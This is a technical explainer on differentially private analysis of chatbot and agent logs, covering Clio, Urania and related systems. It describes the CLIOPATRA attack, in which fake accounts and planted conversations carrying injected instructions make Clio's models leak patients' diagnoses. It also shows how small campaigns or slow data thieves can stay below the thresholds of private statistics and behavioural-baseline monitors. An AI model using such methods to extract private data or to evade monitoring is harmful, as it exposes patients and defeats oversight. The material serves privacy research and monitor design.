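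*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to Clio's design. The researchers built a simplified Clio, without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check, and ran it 200 times on about 100 artificial conversations. Half the runs included one conversation about health. The researchers tried to identify those runs by checking whether any published summary resembled that conversation. Their AUC was 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.53 with their own system, Urania, which adds differential privacy. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not try very hard to detect the conversation.

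### Filling a cluster with fake conversations

A determined attacker can do far better. A minimum cluster size is meant to make it hard to tell which user a description refers to. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations from different accounts, anything its description reveals could apply to any of 50 people. This protects a user only if whoever reads the description doesn't know the other 49.

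Suppose an attacker wants to learn about one patient's conversation and uses 49 fake accounts to hold one very similar conversation each. Clio discards the cluster if it contains only those 49 conversations, but publishes a description if the patient's conversation joins them and brings the total to 50. The attacker wrote the other 49, so anything unfamiliar in the description must have come from the patient. The minimum size helps the attacker, because the cluster appears only when the patient's conversation is in it.

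In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) carried out this kind of attack on their own copy of Clio. They targeted artificial medical conversations, each giving a patient's age, sex, symptoms and disease, which they mixed with real conversations from a public dataset. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and had a list of diseases the patient might have. The attacker planted conversations that resembled the patient's and contained instructions intended to make Clio's models repeat the medical details.

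At its most successful, the attack revealed the disease of 65% of the patients. Its confident answers were almost always right. With as many as 100,000 conversations in the system, the attack still rarely gave a wrong answer, but it worked on fewer patients.

The final privacy check was unreliable and missed serious leaks, probably partly because of the scale it uses. A description of a 43-year-old woman with joint pain and lupus doesn't identify her to a stranger, so a model could reasonably give it a good score. But a colleague who already knows her age and her joint pain would learn that she has lupus.

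Annamalai and colleagues report that Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice but accepted that such attacks are a risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details, both in the first summaries and in the cluster descriptions, and tighter limits on who can use Clio.

The practical objection has some force because Clio works on a sample of conversations, and an attacker can't choose which ones it takes. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to expect 49 of them in the sample, and the patient's conversation would have only a 0.1% chance of being included. The attacker also couldn't control the exact number of fakes in the sample, so trying to stop one short of the minimum would usually fail, and the attack would depend on the description giving the patient away.

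Large numbers of fake accounts are plausible, since Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of automated accounts on Claude.ai. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot in which outside researchers use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. Anthropic published the resulting cluster descriptions and commissioned an outside privacy audit, whose testers were "unable to reidentify any users or find any violation of our threat model".

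Annamalai and colleagues object that this threat model leaves out the attacker they describe. An outside researcher, or a friend of one, could know what a study will look at and when, plant conversations to match, and then read the published results. The criticism seems fair. The audit is decent evidence that people using the system as intended won't identify anyone, but it doesn't cover someone who tampers with the data first. The risk to most users today is probably small, mainly because the attack would take a lot of effort to learn one person's secret.

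Better filters could make the attack harder, but they would still depend on a model recognising every disguised leak. If the minimum were raised from 50 to 500, the attacker would need 499 fakes instead of 49. A formal guarantee has to hold even if the attacker controls every other conversation in the data, so it must limit how much any one conversation can change what the provider publishes. Urania does this with differential privacy.

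## What does differential privacy guarantee, and how is it added to usage statistics?

Suppose a provider publishes the exact number of accounts whose users asked about lupus last week. An attacker who knows what everyone except one patient asked can subtract the others from the total and learn whether the patient asked too. Differential privacy prevents this by adding randomness to the published result.

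Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. The US Census Bureau has since adopted it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Google and Apple have also adopted it, according to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*.

### The definition

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. M is the program that turns a dataset into a published result, including its random steps. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

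Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the record is in the data can raise that estimate to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) after seeing the result, even if they know every other record.

| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | Greatest certainty an attacker can reach from 50% |
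|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker will often learn much less. But a system can satisfy the definition with an ε so large that the guarantee is very weak.

The δ term allows a small chance of breaking the limit, and δ has to be tiny. A program that published each record in full with a one-in-a-million probability would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.000001, but on a million records it would expose one person on average.

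The attack with 49 fake conversations relies on the cluster appearing only when the patient's conversation is in it. Suppose the provider adds random noise to the cluster's size before comparing it with the minimum of 50, using the Laplace method described below with ε = 1. The cluster then appears 50% of the time with the patient's conversation and 18% of the time without it. An attacker who was 50% sure that the conversation was included becomes 73% sure after seeing the cluster, which is exactly the limit in the table. The noise protects only the decision to publish, so the cluster's description would need separate protection.

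Differential privacy also does not prevent readers from drawing conclusions about an individual from a general pattern, whatever the value of ε. If statistics show that most clinics chase debts in September, a reader can guess that a particular clinic does too, whether or not its records were in the data.

### What counts as one person's data?

The guarantee covers one record, which the provider could define as a single request, a whole conversation or task, or everything from one account. This choice can determine whether the guarantee offers meaningful protection when an agent sends many requests, though it makes little difference for someone who asks a chatbot one question a month.

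Suppose the clinic's agent completes 20 tasks on each of the month's 22 working days, and each task takes 10 requests. The provider publishes a statistic for the month with an ε of 0.1 per record. Removing each of the clinic's records can multiply the ratio by up to e^0.1, so the ε for the clinic as a whole is 0.1 times its number of records.

| What counts as one record | Records from the clinic | ε for the clinic as a whole |
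|---|---|---|
| A request | 4,400 | 440 |
| A task | 440 | 44 |
| An account | 1 | 0.1 |

An ε of 44 allows a ratio of about 10^19, which is effectively no guarantee. The heaviest users therefore get the least protection, and agents turn people who type very little into heavy users.

Protecting whole accounts is much better but still imperfect. A person with ten accounts gets a tenth of the protection. A guarantee for the clinic's account covers the test result of Hale, the patient who disputed a charge, but Hale isn't the account holder and may also appear in the records of an insurer that uses the same AI service.

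To protect an account, the provider has to limit how much the account can contribute. One way is to keep only a fixed number of its records, chosen at random. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) instead scales down each user's contribution. The system gives every record a total weight of at most 1 and can divide that weight among several topics from a fixed list. If a user's weights add up to more than a cap, the system reduces them all by the same factor so that their total equals the cap.

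If the clinic's 440 tasks consist of 300 on bookkeeping, 100 on letters and 40 on scheduling, and the cap is 11, the clinic adds 7.5 to the total for bookkeeping, 2.5 to letters and 1 to scheduling. An account with five tasks is under the cap, so all five count in full. The capped totals describe what typical users do more than how much work agents do overall, and the provider may or may not want that.

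### Laplace noise on a total

The simplest private statistic is a count with noise. The provider computes the true number and adds a random amount from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its height at *x* is

(1/2*b*) × e^(−|*x*|/*b*),

where *b*, the scale, sets how widely the noise spreads. If one account can change the count by at most Δ, the provider sets *b* = Δ/ε. Adding or removing the account shifts the whole curve sideways by at most Δ. This changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*), which is e^ε, as the definition requires.

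Suppose 3,000 accounts used an agent to reconcile invoices in September, and the provider publishes the number with ε = 0.5. Each account can change the count by only 1, so the noise has scale *b* = 2, and the published figure will fall between 2,994 and 3,006 about 95% of the time. The same noise on a count for a town with one clinic would make it hard to tell whether the true number was 0 or 1.

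Counting tasks instead of accounts requires more noise, because one account can add many tasks:

| What the provider counts | Most that one account can add | Noise scale at ε = 0.5 | Range of the noise, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1 | 2 | ±6 |
| Tasks, at most 11 per account | 11 | 22 | ±66 |
| Tasks, at most 440 per account | 440 | 880 | ±2,636 |

A low cap reduces the noise but leaves out more data. With a cap of 11, the count includes only 11 of the clinic's 440 tasks. The provider should choose the cap without looking at the busiest account, since a cap set to match that account would reveal something about it.

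Users have to trust whoever adds the noise, because that party sees the true data first.

### Randomised response on each device

Randomised response removes the need to trust the provider with users' true answers, because each device changes its answer at random before sending it.

Suppose a provider asks 10,000 devices whether their agent opened a medical file today, and the true answer is yes for 1,000 of them. Each device reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite otherwise. A yes is three times as likely from a device whose true answer is yes as from one whose true answer is no, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

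The provider can expect 750 yeses from the 1,000 devices that opened a file and 2,250 from the 9,000 that didn't, or 3,000 in total. Only one yes in four is true, so a yes from any particular device is weak evidence that it opened a file. But the provider would expect 2,500 yeses if no device had opened a file, and each device that opened one adds half a yes on average. From the extra 500 yeses, the provider can therefore estimate that 1,000 devices opened a file.

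Randomised response is less accurate than adding Laplace noise to a central count. Chance alone moves the randomised response estimate by up to about 170 devices in either direction, 95% of the time, while Laplace noise with the same ε would move a central count by about 3. With a million devices, the range for randomised response grows to about ±1,700, while the range for the central count stays at ±3. As a share of all devices, however, the error from randomised response falls from 1.7% to 0.17%, so the method suits companies with a very large number of users and questions about common behaviour.

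### How the privacy loss adds up

Every release reveals a little more about the underlying data. Urania uses the simplest accounting, in which the ε and δ values of successive releases add up. If a provider publishes a weekly count with ε = 0.5, the total ε after a year is 26 for any account that appears every week.

Repetition weakens the privacy guarantee because independent noise averages out. Suppose a device answers the medical-file question every day for 30 days, with fresh randomness each time. It will report yes on about 22 or 23 days if the true answer is always yes, and on about 7 or 8 if it is always no. By then the total ε has reached 33, and anyone with the full series can easily tell the two cases apart.

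Two rules help limit the total privacy loss. Losses from releases about separate groups don't add up, so if each account belongs to only one country, publishing a count for every country causes no more privacy loss than publishing a single count. Further work on a published result also adds no privacy loss, provided that it doesn't go back to the data, so a language model can turn differentially private statistics into an essay without weakening the guarantee.

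Providers usually set a limit on total privacy loss in advance, called the privacy budget, and divide it among the statistics they want. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts conversations by several attributes, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests a doctor suggests, each with several levels of detail. The system splits the budget for building these categories evenly across attributes and levels, so with five attributes and three levels, each step gets a fifteenth. It calculates total privacy loss with a more exact method that can give a lower figure than simple addition, but each additional statistic still leaves less of the budget for the others.

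This makes advertised guarantees hard to compare. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make re-identification impossible, and warns that a lack of standards can hinder effective use of differential privacy. A buyer would need to know at least the ε, what counts as one record, and the period the privacy budget covers. An ε of 1 per conversation with a budget that resets every day is a far weaker guarantee than an ε of 1 per account for a year.

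### Urania, step by step

Urania applies these methods to summaries of chatbot conversations. It follows the same general plan as Clio, but the model that writes the published descriptions never receives the conversations or their summaries. It receives only keywords that have passed through noise. For the clinic's conversation about unpaid invoices, the process would run like this:

1. Urania first builds a list of about 200 permitted keywords. In one version, a model proposes three to five keywords for each conversation, perhaps "invoices", "e-mail" and "HIV test". The system counts how many conversations share each keyword, adds noise, and keeps only those above a threshold. A model then trims the survivors to the final list.
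2. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and another converts the summary into a vector.
3. A differentially private form of k-means finds the centres of the clusters. The system assigns the clinic's conversation to its nearest centre but never publishes the assignment.
4. Urania adds noise to each cluster's size and drops the cluster if the result is too small.
5. From each remaining cluster, Urania takes a sample of conversations, and a model chooses up to five keywords from the permitted list for each one. The system adds noise to the totals and keeps the most frequent keywords.
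6. A model reads those keywords and writes a title and a two-sentence description. This adds nothing to the privacy loss, because the keywords are already private.

The threshold in the first step is largely what keeps out rare details. Suppose each conversation can contribute five keywords, and the provider sets ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 for this step. Urania's formula gives a threshold of 66. A keyword that appears in only one conversation, such as "Hale", has less than a one-in-five-million chance of passing. A keyword that appears in 66 conversations passes a little less than half the time, and one that appears in 133 always passes.

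Like a limit on tasks, the five-keyword limit caps contributions, but it applies to each conversation. Urania protects one conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave protection for all of a user's conversations as an open problem. Razeghi explains that this is hard to add because a user with many conversations can influence both the choice of cluster centres and the statistics for several clusters. The system would have to limit the user's effect on every step.

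### What Urania loses in quality

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared its summaries with those from their simplified, non-private version of Clio. They took the keywords for one version of the list from WildChat, another public collection.

The main runs varied the ε for clustering and for keyword counts. Checking cluster sizes and building the keyword list each added 1 to ε, so the totals are higher than those settings alone.

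| Liu and colleagues' name for the setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Share of the non-private version's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows a ratio of 148 between the two probabilities. At that setting, Urania lost almost all the topics, and private clustering seems to be the main cause. With a smaller privacy budget, the algorithm produced fewer usable centres and put many of them far from any real conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

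A better keyword list helped somewhat. At the "low privacy" setting, the share of topics rose from 46% to 59% when a language model, rather than a formula based on word frequencies, proposed the keywords.

Urania appears to do much better on other measures. A language model that compared pairs of summaries preferred Urania's to the non-private system's 62 to 70% of the time. But both kinds were poor, averaging below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. The paper's examples are also discouraging. In one, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice such losses of detail more readily than a language model does.

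Urania reports that an attack meant to detect one health conversation did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53, in runs with ε = 21. At that setting, adding or removing one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of more than a billion, so the guarantee is too weak to explain why the attack failed. It more likely failed because Urania publishes vague summaries and the attack itself was weak.

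### Newer versions, and a trial on Gemini

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several people who worked on Urania, aims to replace Urania's weakest part and uses no vectors or clustering. It counts keywords across all the conversations, adds noise to the counts, and gives the keywords that pass a threshold to a language model, which proposes a set of topics. A model then sorts each conversation into one topic, and the process repeats within each topic to find subtopics. Each level of the hierarchy uses up part of the privacy budget, but having more topics on a level doesn't use up more of it, because each conversation belongs to only one of them.

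The advantage is that the results worsen more gradually as the privacy budget shrinks. With a small budget, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. With no budget, the model guesses what people might talk about. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, CALLIOPE's clusters matched human-labelled categories better than Urania's and had more accurate names. The two systems scored similarly on measures of how well the clusters hold together, which ignore the names.

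A list of topics also doesn't show which facts occur together. For example, it might show that agents often open medical files and often send e-mails, but not how often they do both in the same task. Chen and colleagues address this by publishing a table of invented rows whose combinations of attributes roughly match those in the real data. On questions about WildChat that had a definite answer, an AI agent given only this table was right 12.7 percentage points more often, on average, than one given the output of the best competing method.

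Google has also used Urania on 2.1 million real Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 800 clusters, such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing". The total ε is at most 0.04 and δ is zero, which is a far stronger guarantee than any in the original tests.

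This is possible partly because noise of a given size matters less in a larger dataset, and partly because the study sampled conversations at random, so an outsider can't know whether any particular one was included. If each conversation has a 1% chance of inclusion, an analysis with an ε of 1 has an effective ε of only about 0.017.

The guarantee again applies to a single conversation. For someone with 100 conversations about images, the limit on the total rises from 0.04 to 4, and an attacker's maximum certainty rises from 51% to 98%. The real risk is probably much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out that level of certainty.

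Tucker-Ray and colleagues couldn't read the conversations to check whether the model had sorted them correctly, and they treat the results as showing directions more than exact values. They also can't tell whether a user came back for a second conversation. That limitation is reasonable for a study of how people edit photographs, but it wouldn't work for a monitor that needs to link a user's requests.

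### Telemetry from devices that run their own models

All these systems start with conversations that a provider already holds. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the provider may hold no conversations but will still want to know whether the software works. Vinjam and Narukulla, two independent researchers, propose a design for this case in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026). They argue that most AI models should run locally on personal computers and office workstations, an arrangement known as edge computing.

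Their telemetry would measure how often models load, how fast they run, how long queries are and how users rate the results. Each device would add Laplace noise to its numbers before sending them. To report topics, it would sort each query into one of *K* groups and use a form of randomised response. It would name the true group with a probability of

e^ε/(e^ε + *K* − 1)

and otherwise pick one of the other groups at random. A local program would collect at least 1,000 of these reports before transmitting them. It would also keep track of the privacy budget and refuse to send anything that exceeded it. The telemetry would never record the text of queries or responses, users' identities or details of their sessions.

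Vinjam and Narukulla don't report a test of this design or recommend a value for ε, so its accuracy is unknown, but their formula allows a rough estimate. With 20 topics and ε = 1, a report names the true topic only 12.5% of the time. If 10% of queries are about bookkeeping, a batch of 1,000 reports would estimate that share to within about 18 percentage points, which is nearly useless. A million reports would narrow that to about 0.6 points. Meeting the minimum batch size therefore doesn't ensure useful statistics, and the company would have to combine many batches.

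It is also unclear how much the batches add to privacy, because the design doesn't specify whether a batch mixes reports from several devices. Elsewhere in the paper, Vinjam and Narukulla assume that a person makes 30 queries a day. At that rate, one person's computer would take 33 days to fill a batch alone, and every report in the batch would come from that person.

The privacy budget may be a bigger obstacle. If each report uses ε = 1 and the values simply add up, a device that reports 30 queries in one day uses a total ε of 30. A device with a sensible limit would stop sending reports after a handful of queries, and an agent that made hundreds of requests could reach the limit within minutes. The device could report on a small random sample of its queries, but then an accurate estimate would require more devices.

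The design measures how models run and what people use them for. It could show that a new version of a model runs slowly on certain laptops, or that bookkeeping has become more popular. It does not measure harm, so it would not show that the clinic's agent had paid Hale a refund without permission.

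## Why can private statistics reveal a trend but not identify one harmful agent?

Suppose the telemetry did measure harm, with every account reporting whether its agent had made a payment without permission. With differential privacy, the provider could estimate how many accounts were affected. It could not reliably tell whether the clinic was one of them, because the published result would be almost equally likely whether or not the clinic's agent had paid Hale.

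The definition has no exception for harmful accounts, so it limits what an investigator can learn about one fraudster as strictly as what a snooper can learn about one patient. A short calculation shows how low that limit is.

### The ceiling on detection

Take a monitor that sees only the private output and must decide whether to raise an alarm about one account. Some outputs set off the alarm and others don't. Let S be the set of outputs that do. Let D be the data if the account is harmful, and D′ the data if the same account is harmless and everyone else's data is unchanged. The detection rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], and the false alarm rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

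detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ.

Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, which keeps the monitor from ever being certain:

1 − false alarm rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − detection rate) + δ.

With δ close to zero, the two limits allow the following detection rates at best:

| ε for the whole account | False alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 | False alarm rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011% | 1.1% |
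| 1 | 0.027% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.55% | 55% |
| 8 | 30% | 99.97% |

Flagging one account in 10,000 at random would catch 0.01% of the harmful ones, and at ε = 1 the best possible monitor would do only 2.7 times better. If 100 of a million accounts are harmful, it would flag about 100 harmless users and most likely catch nobody. At ε = 8 it could catch 30 of the 100, but patients would have very little protection from a snooper. A large δ would also raise the limit on detection, but only by giving up the privacy guarantee.

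The formula assumes that the guarantee covers a change in one account's data. Some guarantees cover only adding or removing an account, so a change counts as a removal followed by an addition, which can double the ε in the formula. The ε does not double for a count of harmful accounts, because a harmless account becoming harmful changes the count by the same amount as adding a harmful account.

### Why a better algorithm doesn't help

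The derivation holds however the monitor chooses S, so the limit is the same for a simple threshold, a language model or a team of analysts. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that further processing of a private output can never improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, even if the monitor makes some decisions at random.

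*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) explains that the best available method is the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the output would be if the account were harmful with how probable it would be if not. With Laplace noise, this test can reach the ceiling. Suppose the provider publishes one number for each account, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, plus Laplace noise with ε = 1. To keep false alarms at 1 in 10,000, the monitor must ignore any number below 8.52. A harmful account's number exceeds 8.52 only if its noise is above 7.52, which happens 0.027% of the time, the same figure as in the table.

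A buyer can also use the formula to check a vendor's claims. If a product catches 90% of harmful accounts from private statistics, with one false alarm per 10,000 harmless accounts, its ε must be at least 9.1 (assuming a tiny δ). A vendor that advertised this performance with ε = 1 would be wrong about either the performance or ε. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that generates artificial networks. If a test performs better than the formula allows, the true privacy loss must be larger than promised.

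The ceiling matters less when a guarantee covers single conversations, as Urania's does. The ε for an account with many conversations can be so large that the ceiling practically disappears. The monitor may then be able to find the account, but a snooper may also be able to find a patient who wrote just as often.

A monitor that already holds an account's own record could also use private statistics to detect a harmful agent. The maker of the clinic's bookkeeping product could take private statistics on how many files a bookkeeping agent normally opens and compare them with the clinic's log. The other customers' privacy would be protected, but the alarm would come from the clinic's unprotected log. This could work quite well, but the clinic has to trust the company with its log.

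### How large a campaign has to be

A total can show that several accounts are harmful even if it can't show that one is. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and counts those whose agents did something no legitimate agent does, so the normal count is zero. It publishes the count with ε = 1 and wants at most one false alarm in 10,000 reports.

With Laplace noise added centrally, the threshold is again 8.52. A campaign of 5 accounts sets off the alarm only 1.5% of the time, one of 9 accounts 69% of the time, and one of 12 accounts more than 98% of the time. Nine accounts in a million is a very small campaign, so protecting privacy this way weakens detection only slightly.

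Randomised response does much worse. With ε = 1, each device reports the truth 73% of the time. If no account is harmful, the provider expects about 269,000 yes answers, with a standard deviation of 443. Each harmful account raises the expected count by only 0.46, so a campaign needs about 3,570 accounts to set off the alarm half the time. This assumes that attackers' devices follow the rules, but an attacker who controls a device can make it answer no.

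The central count also becomes less sensitive if the provider reports often. If it divides ε = 1 equally among 30 daily reports, each gets an ε of 1/30 and 30 times as much noise. A campaign would then have to involve about 256 accounts to have an even chance of being detected on a given day. Daily reports for a year under the same total ε would raise the figure to about 3,110, which is not much better than a single round of randomised response.

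The figure of 256 is based on one false alarm in 10,000 daily reports. At one in 10,000 months, it would rise to about 358. A provider that accepts a δ of one in a million could lower the 256 to about 190 with the more exact accounting of Kairouz and colleagues' composition theorem.

Waiting helps more if the same accounts stay active all month, because the provider can average the 30 daily reports and cancel some of the noise. A campaign then needs about 30 accounts to have an even chance of detection, compared with 9 under a single monthly report. Daily reporting therefore gives the provider a chance to catch a large campaign early, but the provider is more likely to miss small ones.

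Real counts are rarely zero. Suppose instead that a classifier flags about 400 accounts in a normal period, mostly by mistake, and that this number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A campaign now has to stand out from the ordinary fluctuation as well as the privacy noise:

| What the provider publishes | Campaign size for an even chance of detection, normal count always 0 | The same, normal count about 400 |
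|---|---|---|
| Exact count, with no privacy | 1 | 75 |
| One central count, ε = 1 | 9 | 75 |
| One of 30 daily central counts, total ε = 1 | 256 | 263 |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | about 3,570 | about 3,570 |

The fluctuation raises all three private figures, though the increase for randomised response is less than one account. It matters most for the single central count. A campaign would need about 75 accounts to be detectable there even without privacy protection, so adding the noise barely raises the number.

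Chance alone would also produce a standard deviation of roughly 20. News stories, holidays and classifier updates would cause larger swings, so the provider might mistake a change in its own software for a campaign.

### Protecting everyone except the targets

Researchers have tried to get around this limit by excluding some people from the privacy guarantee. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) divides a population into protected people and targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. Nobody knows in advance who is a target, but an investigation can find out, though it takes resources. The private data consists of each person's links to others. The guarantee covers protected people's links, but it does not cover who is a target or the links between targets.

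An AI company could apply this to accounts, with shared payment cards or network addresses as the links. The search would go like this:

1. Start from one known harmful account and investigate every account linked to it.
2. If any of those are harmful, investigate the accounts linked to them, and continue until there are no new harmful accounts to follow.
3. Give every remaining account a score for closeness to the harmful accounts, such as the number of neighbours they share, and add Laplace noise to it.
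4. Investigate accounts in order of their noisy scores. When one turns out to be harmful, start again from there.

Only the third step uses up privacy budget, so the total ε depends on the number of separate clusters of targets the search finds, not on how many people it investigates. If it finds *k* clusters, the total is (*k* − 1) times the ε of each jump to a new cluster. The method is therefore much better suited to finding a few large rings than many lone offenders.

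Kearns and colleagues tested the method on two real networks, one of film actors who had appeared together and one of scientists who had written papers together, with artificially chosen targets. The larger network had 956,043 people. They used an ε of 0.05 for each new cluster, and the total stayed below 0.7. When one cluster was much larger than the rest, the private search found nearly as many targets as an ordinary search with the same number of investigations. The private search fell further behind when several clusters were similar in size. When all the clusters were small, both searches found few targets.

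A total ε below 0.7 strongly limits what someone can learn about protected people from the final list of targets, but it doesn't limit what investigators learn while finding those targets. Kearns and colleagues point out that investigating everyone would satisfy their definition perfectly, with ε = 0, because the result wouldn't depend on anyone's links. For a clinic worried about employees reading its log, that would be the worst possible outcome. The method also assumes that investigations always give the right answer, so it doesn't protect a harmless user whom an investigator wrongly labels a target.

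### Searching by groups

Group testing reduces the need to investigate people individually. During the Second World War, a statistician proposed mixing blood samples from several US draftees and testing the mixture for syphilis, so that one negative result would clear the whole group. *Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection* (Bittner, Sarwate and Wright, 2018) uses a similar idea to find one anomalous person, while giving differential privacy to everyone except that person.

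Each person has a suspicion score, and the anomaly's score is above everyone else's. The search splits the population in two and queries the highest score in each half, with Laplace noise added. It then raises the estimated probability that the anomaly is in the half with the higher noisy score, splits the population again, and repeats until one person stands out. The noise only has to hide a normal person's score, so an extreme anomaly can still be visible through it.

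Every question adds to the privacy loss of the harmless people. If one account in a million is harmful and its score is twice the maximum for harmless accounts, a formula from Bittner and colleagues shows that finding it with 99% confidence takes up to about 180 questions on average. With ε = 1 per question, the total ε is then about 180. Choosing the best ε per question lowers that total only to about 130, which still gives no protection in practice. The formula gives an upper limit, and a more extreme score would require fewer questions, but the method doesn't look promising for finding a careful attacker who stays close to normal.

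In tests on data from Yahoo, searches that stopped early because they ran out of privacy budget made many errors. The method also assumes that there is exactly one anomaly and the data comes from a sensor that can measure groups without measuring individuals. An AI provider's logs are individual records from the start, so users would have to trust whoever computes the answers.

### Giving less privacy to unusual records

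Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, use the data to determine which records get less privacy protection. They call a record anomalous if no more than β records, including itself, lie within a certain distance of it. Normal records get the full guarantee, and so do records that would become normal if someone added or removed a few others. The more unusual any other record is, the less protection it gets.

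The results are much better than with ordinary differential privacy. On 284,807 card transactions with ε = 0.1, a differentially private method found 52.5% of the anomalies, and the new method found 99.7%. The paper reports the same figures for a synthetic dataset, so there may be a copying error, but the results on truck-fault data were similar, at 52.6% and 99.5%. The new method did worse on 3,772 thyroid records, where it found 90% of the anomalies but 69% of its alarms were false. These percentages measure agreement with the same detector run without privacy protection, so they don't show how much actual fraud the method would catch.

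At ε = 0.1, a detection rate of 52.5% requires a false alarm rate of at least 47.5% when the question is whether a particular transaction took place. More than 99% of the card transactions flagged by the differentially private method were still real anomalies, because each normal transaction had more than 1,000 similar ones nearby, which made it easy to clear without revealing anything about one person. But if someone asked about an isolated transaction that had never taken place, the method would report it as a real anomaly 47.5% of the time, so its answer is weak evidence that any particular person made such a transaction.

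The main objection to this approach is that unusual people are often harmless. A patient with a rare disease has an unusual record and may need privacy more than most. Asif and colleagues describe a definition, tailored differential privacy, whose inventors made the opposite choice and gave outliers more protection when publishing counts.

Harmful accounts can also look normal. In the card data, β was 1,022, so a group of 1,023 nearly identical fraudulent transactions would count as normal and receive the full privacy guarantee. An attacker could get the same protection by running enough similar accounts.

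Another proposal, *DPOAD* (2022), gives the ordinary guarantee to a chosen percentage of the data and less protection to the rest. It notes that earlier methods each defined their own weaker form of privacy and mostly worked only in limited cases. A provider that advertises a "differentially private" detector of individual anomalies should therefore say which people the guarantee doesn't cover.

### From a rising count to an account

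None of these experiments used records of AI agents. Liu and colleagues mention detecting safety policy violations as a possible use of Urania, a newer system for chatbot logs, but they evaluated the quality of its summaries and didn't measure whether it could detect abuse.

One of the paper's results suggests that a provider relying on such summaries might miss a small category of abuse. Between the two weakest privacy settings, the number of topics fell steeply while the number of summaries fell by only 11%, and the paper couldn't determine which kinds of topic had disappeared.

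Private statistics are best for measuring a known kind of abuse across many accounts. A provider could use them to learn whether invoice fraud attempts are growing, whether they fell after it introduced a new filter, or whether they are more common in one product than another. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) describes outlier detection and privacy as "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and takes this approach, publishing noisy counts of outliers without identifying any of them.

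Private statistics are less suited to discovering a new kind of abuse. The provider can notice a campaign of 9 accounts only if it already knows what to count. Urania's threshold would usually keep a new keyword off the list until dozens of conversations shared it.

Private statistics are unsuited to deciding which account is responsible, whether a particular customer's agent exceeded its authority, or whom to ban. If the count of invoice frauds rises from 400 to 600, the provider can be fairly confident that something has changed. But to find the accounts behind the increase, it has to examine individual records that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

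## Can harm be detected from an agent's actions without reading its conversations?

A provider that has to examine individual accounts can look at metadata instead of reading conversations. The metadata shows which tools an agent called, which permissions it used, how much data it moved and when. The monitor learns how each agent normally behaves (its behavioural baseline) and then flags departures from it.

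### Learning what is normal

Suppose the clinic's bookkeeping agent has read an average of 210 rows of patient data a day over the past month, with a standard deviation of 15. The monitor flags any day when the agent reads more than 255 rows, which is 3 standard deviations above the average. September's 212 invoices are well below that limit. Copying the clinic's full list of 6,000 patients would be 386 standard deviations above the average, so even a crude monitor would flag it.

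A slower thief could take 240 rows a day instead. That is only 2 standard deviations above average, and the thief would have the whole list in 25 days. If the monitor updates its baseline every day, the baseline will also gradually rise to include the theft. Catching this thief requires linking activity over weeks, for instance by counting how many different patients' records the agent has opened.

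Some departures from an agent's usual behavior can be detected without statistics. If an agent has only read bank transactions, its first payment is unusual whatever the amount. Baselines therefore work quite well for detecting overreach, but they are much weaker against misuse, where the agent does ordinary things for a bad purpose.

| What the clinic's agent does | What the monitor sees | Innocent activity that looks the same |
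|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole patient list for a thief | Far more rows than usual | Moving the clinic to new software |
| Pays Hale a refund without permission | First use of the power to pay | A refund that the manager asked for |
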